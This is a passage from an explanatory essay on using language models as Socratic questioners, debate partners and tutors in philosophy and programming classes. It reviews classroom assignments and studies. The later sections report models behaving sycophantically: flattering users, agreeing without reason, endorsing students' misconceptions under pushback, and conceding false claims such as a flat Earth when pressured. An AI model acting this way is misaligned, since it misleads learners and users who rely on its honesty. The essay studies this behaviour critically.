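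In a conversation the student has to respond to what the other party has just said, which makes it harder to take part without thinking. A human partner would work too, and when Smithson and Zweber summarised their proposal on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, readers asked why students could not talk to a classmate or the teacher instead. The two had tried both, and found that pairs of students tended to wander off the subject and that oral exams take too long. They cite another teacher's estimate that a week of spoken exams would take about 7 hours for a class of 25 and at least 21 hours for a class of 100.

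One of their assignments begins with a story. Ellen, who is 85, is dying in hospital. Her daughter Denise is with her when Denise's friend Susan brings the family food. Ellen makes offensive remarks about Jewish people, unaware that Susan's family is Jewish, and Denise has to decide whether to confront her mother. The student tells the model to give its single strongest argument for saying nothing, and she takes the other side. In the conversation that Smithson and Zweber print, ChatGPT argues for keeping Ellen's last days peaceful. The student objects that Denise's friendship with Susan will last longer than those days. ChatGPT answers that Denise has a lifetime of shared experience with her mother. The student then asks whether the ending would be a good one if Denise spent it pretending, and by this point the argument has moved from Ellen's comfort to what makes a relationship valuable.

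The student then cuts the conversation down to four pages. She may delete sentences but not rewrite them, at least a third of the remaining text must be hers, and she has to include a link to the full exchange. She is graded on whether each of her replies addresses the point just made, and on things like whether she notices when the model repeats itself or changes its position, but not on whether she wins the debate.

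In 2023 the two teachers graded about 500 of these conversations and suspected cheating in two. Over the same period they graded a little over 300 papers and proved dozens of cases, most involving AI. They also saw no student mistake the conversation for another kind of assignment, as students do when they turn a philosophy paper into a research report. They attribute the low rate of cheating partly to the link, which shows what the student typed, so a cheat would have to copy every message by hand between two chats. They add that ChatGPT seldom made moves that come naturally to students, such as asking what a claim means or setting up an objection with a series of pointed questions.

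This evidence comes from two teachers describing an assignment they designed themselves. Their figures count only the cheating they noticed, so a student who cheated convincingly would be counted as honest. One reader of the blog post thought that even the student in the printed example sounded like ChatGPT, because she opened with phrases such as "These are good arguments". Smithson and Zweber replied that the mangled sentences in the full transcript suggested otherwise. Their point about natural moves has also weakened since 2023, because developers now build models to ask questions. They did not test whether students learned more than they would have from papers. Having read 500 conversations, they can tell a good deal about how much effort students made, but they would need a controlled trial to support their claim that the method teaches philosophy better than was possible before.

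Smithson and Zweber would keep papers for later courses, because someone writing alone has to think of objections without help. They accept that conversations give less practice at this.

### Objections from a drunk tutor

Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, define proleptic reasoning as anticipating objections to an argument, stating them charitably and answering them. They think students can learn it with a model's help. A student who has drafted an argument asks the model for the strongest objections to it, works out which ones hold, and revises. With enough practice she may begin to think of the objections herself.

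They connect this with a remark in the *Meno*, where Socrates says that true opinions run away unless people tie them down by working out the reason for them. A student who holds a true belief but has never heard an objection to it may drop it the first time she hears one. People are also bad at finding objections to what they already think. Darwin noticed that he forgot facts against his conclusions faster than facts in their favour, so he wrote them down at once. Callard concluded from such difficulties that thinking takes two people. Kudina and colleagues agree that a debate between two people is better, but think that a model can imitate one adequately.

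Ballsun-Stanton tells his students to treat ChatGPT as a drunk tutor who is "always authoritative and usually correct". Unlike a calculator, which gives the right product of 3 and 5 every time, the drunk tutor says the first thing that occurs to him with equal confidence whether it is right or wrong, so the student has to check. In one of the article's worked examples, Claude responded to an essay on temptation and virtue by objecting that repeatedly resisting temptation may deplete a person's willpower. Psychologists have long disagreed about this claim, although it sounds settled. Kudina and colleagues argue that a student learns something from checking an objection like this, whether or not it is sound.

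That is true of students who check the model's output. Kudina had students at Delft and Yale use models to prepare for debates on AI in public decisions, such as who should receive social benefits, and the students caught many references that the models had invented. In Ballsun-Stanton's classes at Macquarie University in Australia, some students liked trying out arguments on a model because they would not look bad in front of classmates. But in a colleague's course on critical thinking, many of the low-effort assignments shared the same structure and flaws, because the students had put nearly the same question to the free version of ChatGPT. The article presents its classroom examples as signs of promise and calls for a formal evaluation.

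The identical essays also suggest a limit on the objections a chatbot raises. Kudina and colleagues quote *On Liberty*, which they credit to both John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill, on the need to defend one's beliefs against "at least the common objections". A model trained on enormous amounts of text is a good source of common objections but, for the same reason, may rarely raise unusual ones. If a whole class rehearses with one model, the students may all come to the debate prepared for the same few objections.

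### Models that argue back

An ordinary chatbot raises objections only if the student asks for them. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) says developers should design models to argue with people from the start. The title alludes to "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of models as programs that string likely words together without understanding them. Without trying to refute that description, the paper calls for "reasonable" parrots that follow three principles: relevance (arguments that fit the task and its context), responsibility (evidence for claims) and freedom (keeping the discussion open).

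They illustrate the need with the example of a child who asks ChatGPT how to persuade her parents to buy her a new smartphone. ChatGPT listed tactics, such as showing responsibility and finding the right moment, and offered to write the speech. It did not ask how old she was or why she wanted the phone. When asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed considerations such as the child's maturity and the family's finances.

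Models tend to drift between positions during an argument, so Musi and colleagues divide the work among four characters with fixed roles. The Socratic parrot challenges the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts her arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. They wrote a short prompt describing the four and tried it on three models. The child now had to say why she needed a phone, and she answered that all her friends had new ones and hers was a bit old. In the Claude version, the Aristotelian parrot identified this as an appeal to popularity.

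In the ChatGPT version of the demonstration, the Eclectic parrot suggests that practical benefits might make "a stronger case to your parents". This helps the child find better reasons for a conclusion she has already reached, which is close to what Plato accused the sophists of teaching. Musi and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the parrots on real users.

In a later experiment, reported in *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 144 undergraduates prepare for debates by talking with AI "peers" that disagreed with them. Each student worked with two peers, one held to detailed rules for skilled disagreement throughout the conversation and one given only the general idea. Students who wanted a challenge preferred the rule-bound peer, while those who wanted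 control liked the other because it would stop pushing back when they asked. A developer who has to please customers will be tempted to build the second kind. Students thought less of the peers' abilities after the researchers told them how they had designed the peers.

### Two classrooms

Tilak, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Socratic Opponent*, describe an introductory psychology course at Virginia Wesleyan University. The nineteen students and their instructor wrote the paper together. In two online sessions, four groups of students questioned a chatbot playing Sigmund Freud and, later in the course, one playing the child psychologist Jean Piaget. Each group agreed on its questions, one student typed them, and the instructor moved from group to group. The students had first heard a lecture on the subject, which helped them judge the replies.

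The paper compares these sessions with two of the class's ordinary online chats, in which students mostly answered the instructor's question and ignored each other. The AI sessions had more turns (94 and 81, against 60 and 34) and much higher transitivity (0.5 in both, against nearly zero). Transitivity measures how often two participants who both exchange messages with a third also exchange messages with each other. But the analysis counted each group as one participant, the student at the keyboard. If four such students each exchange messages with the bot and the instructor, and the instructor exchanges messages with the bot, transitivity is exactly 0.5 regardless of what anyone writes. Tilak and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the typists may have raised the figure.

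The students' comments are more informative. One group kept questioning Freud's theory and complained that the bot "did not sway away from what he thought was correct", so it got some practice in pressing a stubborn respondent. Another felt it was hearing from the "real" scientist and liked that the exchange "didn't feel argumentative". That group seems to have received a lecture and trusted it more than it should have.

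In the second case the model asked the questions. Michael Frank teaches an introductory course on minds and machines at Stanford, with up to 250 students a term. He thinks reading responses, the short reactions students write to prove they have done the reading, are mostly a terrible assignment. In Babies Learning Language's *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* (2026), he describes the replacement he built with his co-instructor, Noah Goodman. The program gives a Gemini model the reading and tells it to examine the student with open-ended questions over three to five exchanges. If the model judges that the student understands the reading, she downloads the transcript, with a short assessment at the top, and sends it to her teaching assistant. Otherwise she has to start again.

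Each section alternated weekly between the tutor and ordinary reading responses. In the midterm survey 61% of students preferred the tutor, 12% thought the two were equivalent and 17% thought the tutor was worse. One critic wrote that it would pass anyone who was good at "spitting back the article". The survey shows that students found the tutor more engaging than an assignment few people enjoy, but not that they understood the readings better. Frank plans to test that in a randomised experiment. He also expects the advantage to fade once such tutors are common. The chat window blocks pasted text, but he predicts that somebody will write a browser plugin to connect it to another model, so that the conversation will be between two copies of Gemini, only one of which has been given the reading.

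### The student as questioner

These exercises differ in who does the asking, and so in what they test.

| Exercise | Who mainly asks or objects | What comes under examination |
|---|---|---|
| Smithson and Zweber: graded conversation | The student | A position she has assigned to the model |
| Kudina and colleagues: rehearsing objections | The model | The student's own argument |
| Musi and colleagues: four parrots | The model | The student's own plan and her reasons for it |
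| Tilak and colleagues: Freud and Piaget bots | The students | A psychologist's theory |
| Babies Learning Language: tutor on readings | The model | The student's grasp of an article |

A student who questions the model practises Socrates' part. In *Large language models (LLMs) are often poor philosophers* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Smithson reports that when his students pressed ChatGPT in argument, it would change the subject, repeat itself, or say something conciliatory and then ignore the problem. He found this annoying until he decided that "chasing an eel" was excellent training. He now tells students to hold the model to the point and not let it confuse the issue, and he calls the virtue they are practising relentlessness. A questioner in an elenchus has to keep pressing an evasive respondent, and students rarely get to do this because the teacher asks the questions in most classrooms.

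Asking good questions is a skill, and a student who only answers a tutor's questions gets no practice in working out which questions matter. In *AI & philosophical activity in courses part 1*, the philosophy teacher Christina Hendricks says she would not want AI to do all the question-asking, because she wants students to learn to ask philosophical questions themselves. When she had ChatGPT list twenty questions on each of three topics, most were factual, such as what the main sources of greenhouse gases are.

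The exercise does not examine the questioner's own beliefs. In the assignment about Ellen, the student argues against whatever side she has given the model. If she privately thinks that Denise should keep quiet, she may spend an hour defending the opposite and never find out whether her real view is consistent. The sincerity rule applies to neither party. Teachers could partly fix this by letting students defend what they believe, but then the student becomes the respondent, and the exercise again depends on how well a model can question her.

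A chatbot that responds badly is also a poor practice partner. In the experiments in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), most models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in conversation than when they judged the same two arguments neutrally, so a student may win with a weak argument and think it was strong. The opposite problem arises when students learn by teaching an AI pupil. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the pupil knows too much, students may stop explaining and checking, and accept its answers.

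### Who judges the practice

Unlike a tennis player who sees her shot go into the net, a beginner in philosophy often cannot tell that an objection is bad. Kudina and colleagues say that models are most valuable to people who already have a lot of background knowledge. This is a serious admission in an argument about teaching, because the judgment students need to practise safely is a large part of what they came to learn.

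Smithson's classes support the worry but also partly answer it. He gives ChatGPT a paper question in front of the class and asks the students how good the essay is, and they all think it is amazing. When they go through it together, they notice that the second section does not address the first, and that by the third the essay has shifted from utilitarianism to a mixture of views. They end up giving it a C+. So beginners can learn to see the flaws, at least with help from a teacher who already sees them. A student arguing with a model alone has no such help until the grade comes back.

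The lesson also needed an essay with flaws that a beginner could find. *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5* (Leiter Reports, 2025) published an essay on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory that GPT-5 had written at a philosopher's request, and called it "alarmingly competent". Better models should make better opponents, but their remaining flaws may be harder to see. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 debates between people and models on a UK political topic. Human judges found the models more persuasive, but a formal system that worked out who had won on logic gave the models much lower marks, while the people still performed respectably. Learning to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good is therefore still worthwhile, but a student who cannot yet do this will lose to the model because it is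 persuasive rather than because its arguments are sound.

The position also assumes that the teacher reads the conversations. Smithson and Zweber say their assignment does not save work, and 500 conversations of four pages each come to 2,000 pages a year between the two of them. Asking students to cut their transcripts makes the reading manageable, but it brings back some of the gap between product and process, because a teacher who never opens the link sees only what the student chose to keep. At Stanford, if half of 250 students use the tutor in a given week, the teaching assistants receive about 125 transcripts, each with a model's verdict at the top, and a tired assistant may read only the verdict.

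*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) calls it impractical to read a whole class's raw chats and adds that students may ask for less help if they know a teacher is reading. Teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended* (2026) wanted the system to flag problems "instead of having to check each individual one", as one put it. Some systems already write summaries of chats for teachers. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), teachers rated more than 140 such summaries on five criteria, including accuracy. Half passed on all five, and only four failed on more than one. Summaries of this quality could show a teacher which pupils are confused, but they would not let her judge how well a pupil handled an objection.

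Models can take over the grading as well. Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026), in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, had 36 master's students in Sweden ask a model to argue for a thesis and then write a reply without AI. Other students, a teacher and six models graded the replies. The researchers conclude that the models' grades generally agreed with the human ones, but five of the six models had an agreement of only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If one model argues with the student, another summarises the exchange and a third grades it, the human teacher no longer has a real role, and the arrangement amounts to the first view without its argument that the student can check everything for herself.

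Human supervisors notice things the model misses. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors supervised an AI maths tutor's messages and could change them. Their most common reason for editing a message, in 44.3% of cases, was to adjust the pace to avoid frustrating the student, often because the Socratic questions had continued after the student lost patience.

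Teachers of larger classes could share the judging with the students. In *PHL 353*, a philosophy assignment at Montana State University, Sheehey asks students to talk with Claude and then write an essay analysing both its replies and the nature of the exchange. Faculty Focus' *Synthetic Socrates Teaching Assistant* describes a course in which students take turns teaching a small group. They report that they prepare harder for their own week than for any exam because they don't want to let the group down. A student who had rehearsed with a model could defend her argument to such a group, and her classmates could ask the questions that nobody has time to ask about her transcript.

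## Whether models can follow a student's beliefs and keep pressing

Everyone in this dispute makes assumptions about how well models question people. Allen and Koralus need models to find real contradictions, Stolz and colleagues doubted that they could anticipate a student's reasoning, and Smithson's students found them hard to pin down. Researchers have since tested a good deal of this, mostly in mathematics and programming, where the right answer is known in advance. A questioner has to follow what the student believes and keep pressing when she resists or drifts off, and a model can do one well and the other badly.

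### The belief behind a wrong answer

A short Python program creates an empty list. It then checks whether the list has anything in it and whether its first item is 1, and prints "safe" unless both are true. A student predicts that the program will crash because an empty list has no first item. She is wrong, since Python stops at the first condition that fails, but her prediction shows that she believes Python always evaluates both sides of an "and".

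In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions, two for each of 30 common misconceptions about Python. Each model saw a question and a wrong answer to it, and had to name the belief behind the answer. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and three GPT-5.6 models were right 85% to 92% of the time when they answered in their own words, and 92% to 98% of the time when they chose from a list of the 30 misconceptions. Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was right just over half the time either way.

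These scores are high, but the task was simpler than interpreting a conversation, because Claude Fable 5 wrote each question so that one particular wrong answer would point to one particular misconception. Even so, Opus 5 scored 97% on the true-or-false questions but 77% on the multiple-choice ones, where a wrong answer leaves more room for interpretation. A remark in conversation is even more open to interpretation. When Laches said that a courageous man stays at his post, he may have believed that nothing else was courage, or he may have given the first example a soldier would think of. A tutor discussing courage would also have no list of 30 misconceptions to choose from.

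Smaller models do much worse. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, about the size that can run on a good home computer. The models had to match 220 examples to a list of 55 algebra misconceptions. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 55% of the time, and Mistral-7B never got above 26%. Yet Mistral-7B was the best of the five at telling right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set. How well a model spots wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it can tell why a student gave them, and a refutation has to start from that reason.

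### From a mistake to a contradiction

A questioner who knows the false belief still has to find a way from it to something the student cannot accept. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, had models plan such routes, and their method is the closest any of these tests comes to an elenchus. In their example, a student has to write a function that returns the square of the average of two numbers. He types x + y / 2, believing that Python adds before it divides, stores the result as z, and returns z times z. For 1 and 3 he expects 4, but the function returns 6.25. The questions go like this:

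1. What are x and y? He answers 1 and 3.
2. What does x + y / 2 come to? He answers 4 / 2, which is 2.
3. What did the function return? It returned 6.25.
4. Then what was z? It must have been 2.5.
5. So what did 1 + 3 / 2 come to? It must have been 2.5, but in step 2 he said it was 2.

Every premise is either the student's own or something he can see on the screen. He has much less choice than Laches about which premise to give up, because the function did return 6.25.

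The researchers gave 14 versions of six models 227 faulty programs, along with the misconception behind each one. GPT-5 produced a sound plan for 85% to 91% of them, depending on how much reasoning it did first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 81% to 87%. GPT-5-mini managed 60% to 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, and a human expert who checked 30 of its verdicts agreed with 77% of them. Once a model had a plan, it could easily turn it into questions, and more than 98% of GPT-5's questions drew out the right step without stating it.

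The failures break one of Socrates' rules, that a refutation must use only premises the other person accepts. One student believed that Python's "pop" command removes a given value from a list, when it actually removes the item at a given position. One step in a model's plan for refuting him stated how "pop" really works. That premise is correct, but the student does not hold it, so the plan corrects him instead of showing him that his own beliefs conflict. Al-Hossami and Bunescu had explicitly told the models not to do this.

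Reasoning from a false belief is hard for a program trained on correct answers. Yeltekin and Bauer also told models to answer as a student with the misconception would. Opus 5 did so 97% of the time, but Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model trained especially for programming, gave the correct answer instead more than half the time. In its written reasoning, it starts from the misconception, then drops it and solves the problem.

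In the planning experiment, though, the models were given the misconception at the start and wrote both the student's lines and the teacher's. A real student might answer step 2 with "I don't know", or say something that shows the diagnosis was wrong.

### Remembering, and choosing what to ask next

An elenchus depends on what the respondent said earlier, but Lee and colleagues found that seeing more of the conversation did not make their five small models better at judging a student's latest answer. They gave each model the answer alone, then with two earlier turns, then with the full conversation. On a set in which three-quarters of the answers were right, more context made all five models worse. The models called an answer wrong 56% of the time when they saw it alone and 80% of the time when they saw the full conversation, while the share of right answers they recognised fell from 44%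 to 20%. More context seemed to help on two other sets, but every answer in those sets was wrong, and the apparent gains came from calling nearly everything a mistake.

One remedy is to keep a separate record of the student's progress. Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor beginners whose Python programs contain bugs. Before the lesson, the model lists three to eight things the student should understand or repair. After each message from the student, it labels the message (as incorrect, confused, off the subject and so on), decides which items she has now demonstrated, and writes the next question. Ordinary software runs the student's code separately. The lesson ends only when the code works and she has demonstrated every item, so a student who repairs the program by luck still has to show that she knows why it works.

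This tutor asked better questions than GPT-4o when it followed plans that another model had checked, scoring 1.63 against 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. It revealed the solution too early in 13% of conversations, against 33% for GPT-4o, but was slightly less accurate about programming. When it wrote its own plans, 41 out of 52 contained a technical error, and a tutor that follows a wrong plan will lead students to wrong conclusions. It also often failed to distinguish students who had understood from those who had merely answered correctly. It recognised only 58% of the messages meant to show understanding and classified the rest as "correct".

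Kopytskyi and colleagues' record contains what the student has got right. For an elenchus, it would also have to contain her false statements, in her own terms, because the questioner argues from them. Allen's protocol keeps such a list.

Choosing the next question is a separate skill. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, studied it for the case where a student asks a chatbot about a broad topic such as tariffs and sanctions. A model first divides the topic into up to 20 subtopics and marks which depend on which. The tutor then has 100 turns to get a simulated student through all of them. The student needs a hidden number of exchanges, k, on each subtopic. After n exchanges the chance of a good answer is n/k, up to a maximum of 1, so if k is 4, the chance after two exchanges is a half. The chance is 0 if the student has not yet mastered the subtopics this one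 depends on.

| Who chose the next subtopic | Students who mastered everything |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Random choice | 28% |
| Separate small program, with a 7-billion-parameter model asking the questions | 78% to 82% |
| GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, given the student's true state | 100% |

As the last row shows, both large models could order the subtopics well once they had the student's state, so they lacked a reliable way to work it out from the conversation. In the second half of a session, Gemini increasingly jumped to the final topic or produced output that the software could not read. The small program did not have this problem because it worked from a short table of results instead of a growing transcript. However, it had an advantage, because Tio and colleagues trained it on students generated by the same formula they used in the test.

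### What a simulated student can show

The students in these experiments were all simulated by a formula, a model or a line in a script. Simulated students cost little, don't tire, and can be reset to exactly the same state for each tutor. They also allow experiments that would be wrong to run on children. For example, Lee and colleagues deliberately gave some tutors a false diagnosis of the student's misconception, and found that these tutors succeeded about as often as tutors with the right one.

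That result may mean the tutors ignored the diagnosis, as the researchers are inclined to think. But the student was GPT-5-mini, and tutoring counted as successful if the model solved a new problem after five turns. Like the model that played the child in Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini may have known the answer all along. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about how much the diagnosis matters to someone who is really confused.

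The SocraticRepair tests have a different problem. On every turn after the first, the software drew the student's state at random from a table, and a "persistent" student had a 35% chance of being incorrect each time. The quality of the tutor's question therefore had no effect on whether confusion followed, so tests like this can show how a tutor responds to confusion but not whether its questions clear it up. Tio and colleagues' formula allows for learning but not for false beliefs. In their sample conversations, the model that words the student's answers does have the student say false things, for instance that a right triangle has three sides of the same length. But the formula only counts exchanges, so the student can progress even if nobody has refuted the mistake.

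Scoring is another source of doubt. When Lee and colleagues counted a success only if the simulated student's reply contained the exact expected answer, 42% of 2,250 conversations succeeded. A model that gave credit for paraphrase and sound reasoning passed 81% of the same conversations, and human raters mostly agreed with it. Models are less reliable as judges of the tutor. Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, in *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, compared a Google model's verdicts on Socratic tutoring with those of twelve people, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.97 on whether the tutor was encouraging, but was typically about 0.2 on whether the tutor had recognised the student's mistake.

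Simulations are therefore most useful for finding the tutor's faults, such as losing track, revealing the solution or calling right answers wrong. Only tests with people can show whether a person gives up a belief.

### ChatGPT as Socrates

A blogger who had been reading about the Socratic method told ChatGPT to play Socrates and examine the blogger's consistency by elenchus, then published two long conversations. The post doesn't give the model version, but ChatGPT's frequent compliments and apologies are typical of 2023.

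In the first conversation, which was about evil, the blogger said early on that evil lies mainly in intentions, so someone who plots harm and fails is still evil. Much later they said that determining evil is "based first on the action". The two claims can be reconciled, for instance by saying that evil lies in the intention but other people can judge only what they see. A questioner would have asked how they fit together, but ChatGPT did not mention the change and moved on to redemption. The blogger said that nobody else can recognise or measure a person's redemption, then a few answers later said that society should consider someone fully redeemed after enough good deeds. ChatGPT restated the new claim approvingly and asked whether society ought to provide opportunities for redemption.

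The nearest thing to aporia also came in this conversation. When ChatGPT asked whether some acts put a person beyond redemption, the blogger replied that they were no longer sure they had a "remotely clear understanding of what redemption means". ChatGPT assured them that it was natural to re-evaluate and asked what the essential parts of redemption were, suggesting self-reflection, change and remorse. The blogger put the subject aside. ChatGPT had asked the right question, but by suggesting answers it left the blogger little time to be at a loss.

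For the second conversation, about *arete*, the Greek word for excellence or virtue, the blogger wrote harsher instructions, telling ChatGPT to be relentless and sarcastic and to trap them in an inconsistent position. The blogger had described a friend, a skilled pilot and a good father, as having arete, and had listed practical skill as part of it. ChatGPT began well by asking whether the friend would still have arete if an injury took away his skill. The blogger said yes, because arete means doing one's best with what fate provides. Socrates uses cases like this to make a respondent revise a definition, but ChatGPT did not point out that the blogger had revised theirs.

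After that, ChatGPT mostly agreed. The blogger grew irritated and began to contradict themselves on purpose, saying that whoever can force through a definition of arete has the correct one. Earlier they had said that each person must work it out, and that it was in some real sense shared. ChatGPT restated the new view and asked how people might pursue arete authentically. Finally, the blogger asked outright whether there were any inconsistencies, and ChatGPT immediately named a real one. Asked to reconcile the claims, the blogger dropped the more sensible one and kept the claim about power, which ChatGPT accepted. It then asked a good question, whether someone who gained power by deceit would have arete. Instead of answering, the blogger asked again about remaining inconsistencies. The conversation ends with ChatGPT finding another, between the claim about power and the original definition,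 which had included moral excellence.

ChatGPT could evidently follow the argument, since it reached back over many turns for both contradictions. It raised them only on request, and neither produced aporia. The blogger was partly to blame, because by the end they were no longer saying what they believed, so a refutation could not unsettle their beliefs. Socrates checked that the slave boy meant his answers, but ChatGPT never asked the blogger whether they meant theirs.

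### Why approval favours agreement

The most likely reason for this passivity is the last stage of training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people prefer. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and the reward is the same whether they liked a reply because it was true or because it flattered them. A slight preference for agreement, repeated over a great many comparisons, makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree or yield without good reason.

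The problem is worse for a student who cannot yet see that she is wrong. If she rates the reply right away, a refutation will look to her like the chatbot's mistake. Any benefit comes later, when nobody is collecting ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company traced this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

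Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured how a sycophantic chatbot affects learners. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair, each with four planted errors. One program was meant to predict income and the other wine quality. The study used two chatbots, which both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on the student's misconceptions, but one also had instructions to be sycophantic. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers varied the order. Students first wrote down their theories about what was wrong, so that the chatbots would have beliefs to agree or disagree with. They then had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

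Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the scale for false statements, so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. Scores rose significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot, particularly for beliefs that had been wrong at the start, but not with the sycophantic one. The number of correct beliefs, however, did not differ significantly between the two. A student who moves from −60 to −10 has become much less sure of a mistake but still holds it. The experiment therefore shows that the sycophantic chatbot did less to reduce students' confidence in their wrong beliefs, but not that it left them with more wrong beliefs.

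The repaired programs differed more clearly. On a scale from 0% for the faulty program to 100% for the fully repaired one, students reached 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the other. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions.

Bo and colleagues had told one chatbot to agree with its users, so the gap is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary products. One student's case also shows the limits of correction. The student thought the income program could not be overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot said this was wrong, but the student ignored it and later rated it unreliable. A tutor using the elenchus would have asked what an overfitted program's scores look like on old and new data, then had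 the student look at the scores on the screen.

### Giving way under pressure

Later models that were not instructed to agree do better but still give in. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six school and university subjects. A scripted student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The test covers 252 misconceptions, each with three kinds of pushback and three levels of confidence. The table gives the share of final replies that endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

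| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With advanced terms that do not apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| By citing notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| By asking for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three together | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models held firm about six times in seven. The two had different weaknesses, so a school could not infer from a tutor's response to one kind of pushback how well it would handle another. The student's apparent confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2.

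These rates are probably too low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the replies, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic, although the final count included 322 of them. When the researchers rechecked 98 replies that both models had passed, they found that ten were sycophantic. If the other passed replies were sycophantic in the same proportion, the true rate would be above 20%.

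One objection to tests of this kind is that a tutor may be wise to soften a correction, since harsh feedback can make students give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and do not count warmth or tact as a failure. They fail a tutor only if it leaves the student with support for the mistake.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied much heavier pressure to facts that hardly anyone doubts. They told models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. When the models rejected these claims, the researchers tried to get them to accept the claims without offering any evidence about the Earth or the Moon. Instead, they appealed to friendship, cast doubt on whether a model can know anything, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing.

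All sixteen models yielded at some point. The eight available in October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns. The other eight, tested in February 2026, included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these no longer yielded to appeals to friendship. They pointed out the inconsistency in what the user was asking, rejected the premise and let the conversation fail rather than give up the claim. They eventually yielded to arguments about the limits of their own knowledge and to criticism of how they were arguing.

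The count may make models look weaker than they are in ordinary use. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, and did not report how often this happened. They did not try the same script on people, some of whom might also give way just to end the conversation.

The pattern of the failures is still relevant to the elenchus. Sokol and colleagues confronted each model with a conflict between an obvious truth and a general principle it had conceded. A sensible respondent in that position gives up the principle. A respondent can also admit to having no answer to the argument and keep the belief, as most people do with sceptical puzzles, but no model did this at the point where it gave way. A student who is not a philosopher is unlikely to attack a tutor like this, but she may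 well say that nobody can really know whether her two claims conflict.

### Objections made to order

A developer who worries about sycophancy may tell a model to challenge everything, which produces the opposite fault of objecting indiscriminately. In the conversation about evil, the blogger reminded ChatGPT that its role was to find counterexamples, and it then raised four objections at once. Two of them were that ideas of evil vary between cultures and that "significant harm" is subjective. Both could be raised against almost any definition of a moral word, and they had little to do with what the blogger had said. The blogger dismissed them in a sentence or two each and asked for only the best objection in future.

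Students are less able to dismiss a bad objection, and they may meet many. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) examines students who reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, the kind of hidden mistake a good questioner brings to light. Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception in 70.5% of 61 such students but wrongly attributed one to 8.9% of the 2,221 students whose reasoning was sound. Because sound reasoning was far more common, that comes to about 198 false detections against 43 correct ones, so the model would have wrongly challenged four or five students for every one it rightly challenged. Gemma 4, an open model, detected 83.6% of the misconceptions but would have wrongly challenged nearly eight students for each one it caught. An older and much simpler type of program, trained for this one task, detected only 57.4% but wrongly attributed misconceptions to about 16 students.

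How much harm this does depends on what the tutor does next. If it tells a student her reasoning is flawed when it is sound, she may lose confidence in something true. If it asks how she got her answer, she loses half a minute explaining. Gemini 3 Flash put a further 18% of the students with hidden mistakes into a category meaning "needs clarification", and a tutor could question those students without telling them they were wrong. Socrates also asks Laches what he means before arguing with him.

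Models may well agree when asked to and object when asked to for the same reason, which is that their replies depend more on what someone wants from the conversation than on what the student has claimed. ChatGPT's behaviour with the blogger is consistent with this. It agreed until the blogger asked for an inconsistency, then supplied one. Because the blogger had planted some, the answer the blogger wanted was also correct. To find out whether a model objects because of the student's beliefs or because of its instructions, researchers could give it the same instructions with several sets of beliefs, some consistent and some not, and count how often it objects to each. The tests described above come close to this for mathematics and programming, but they do not cover beliefs about lying or courage.

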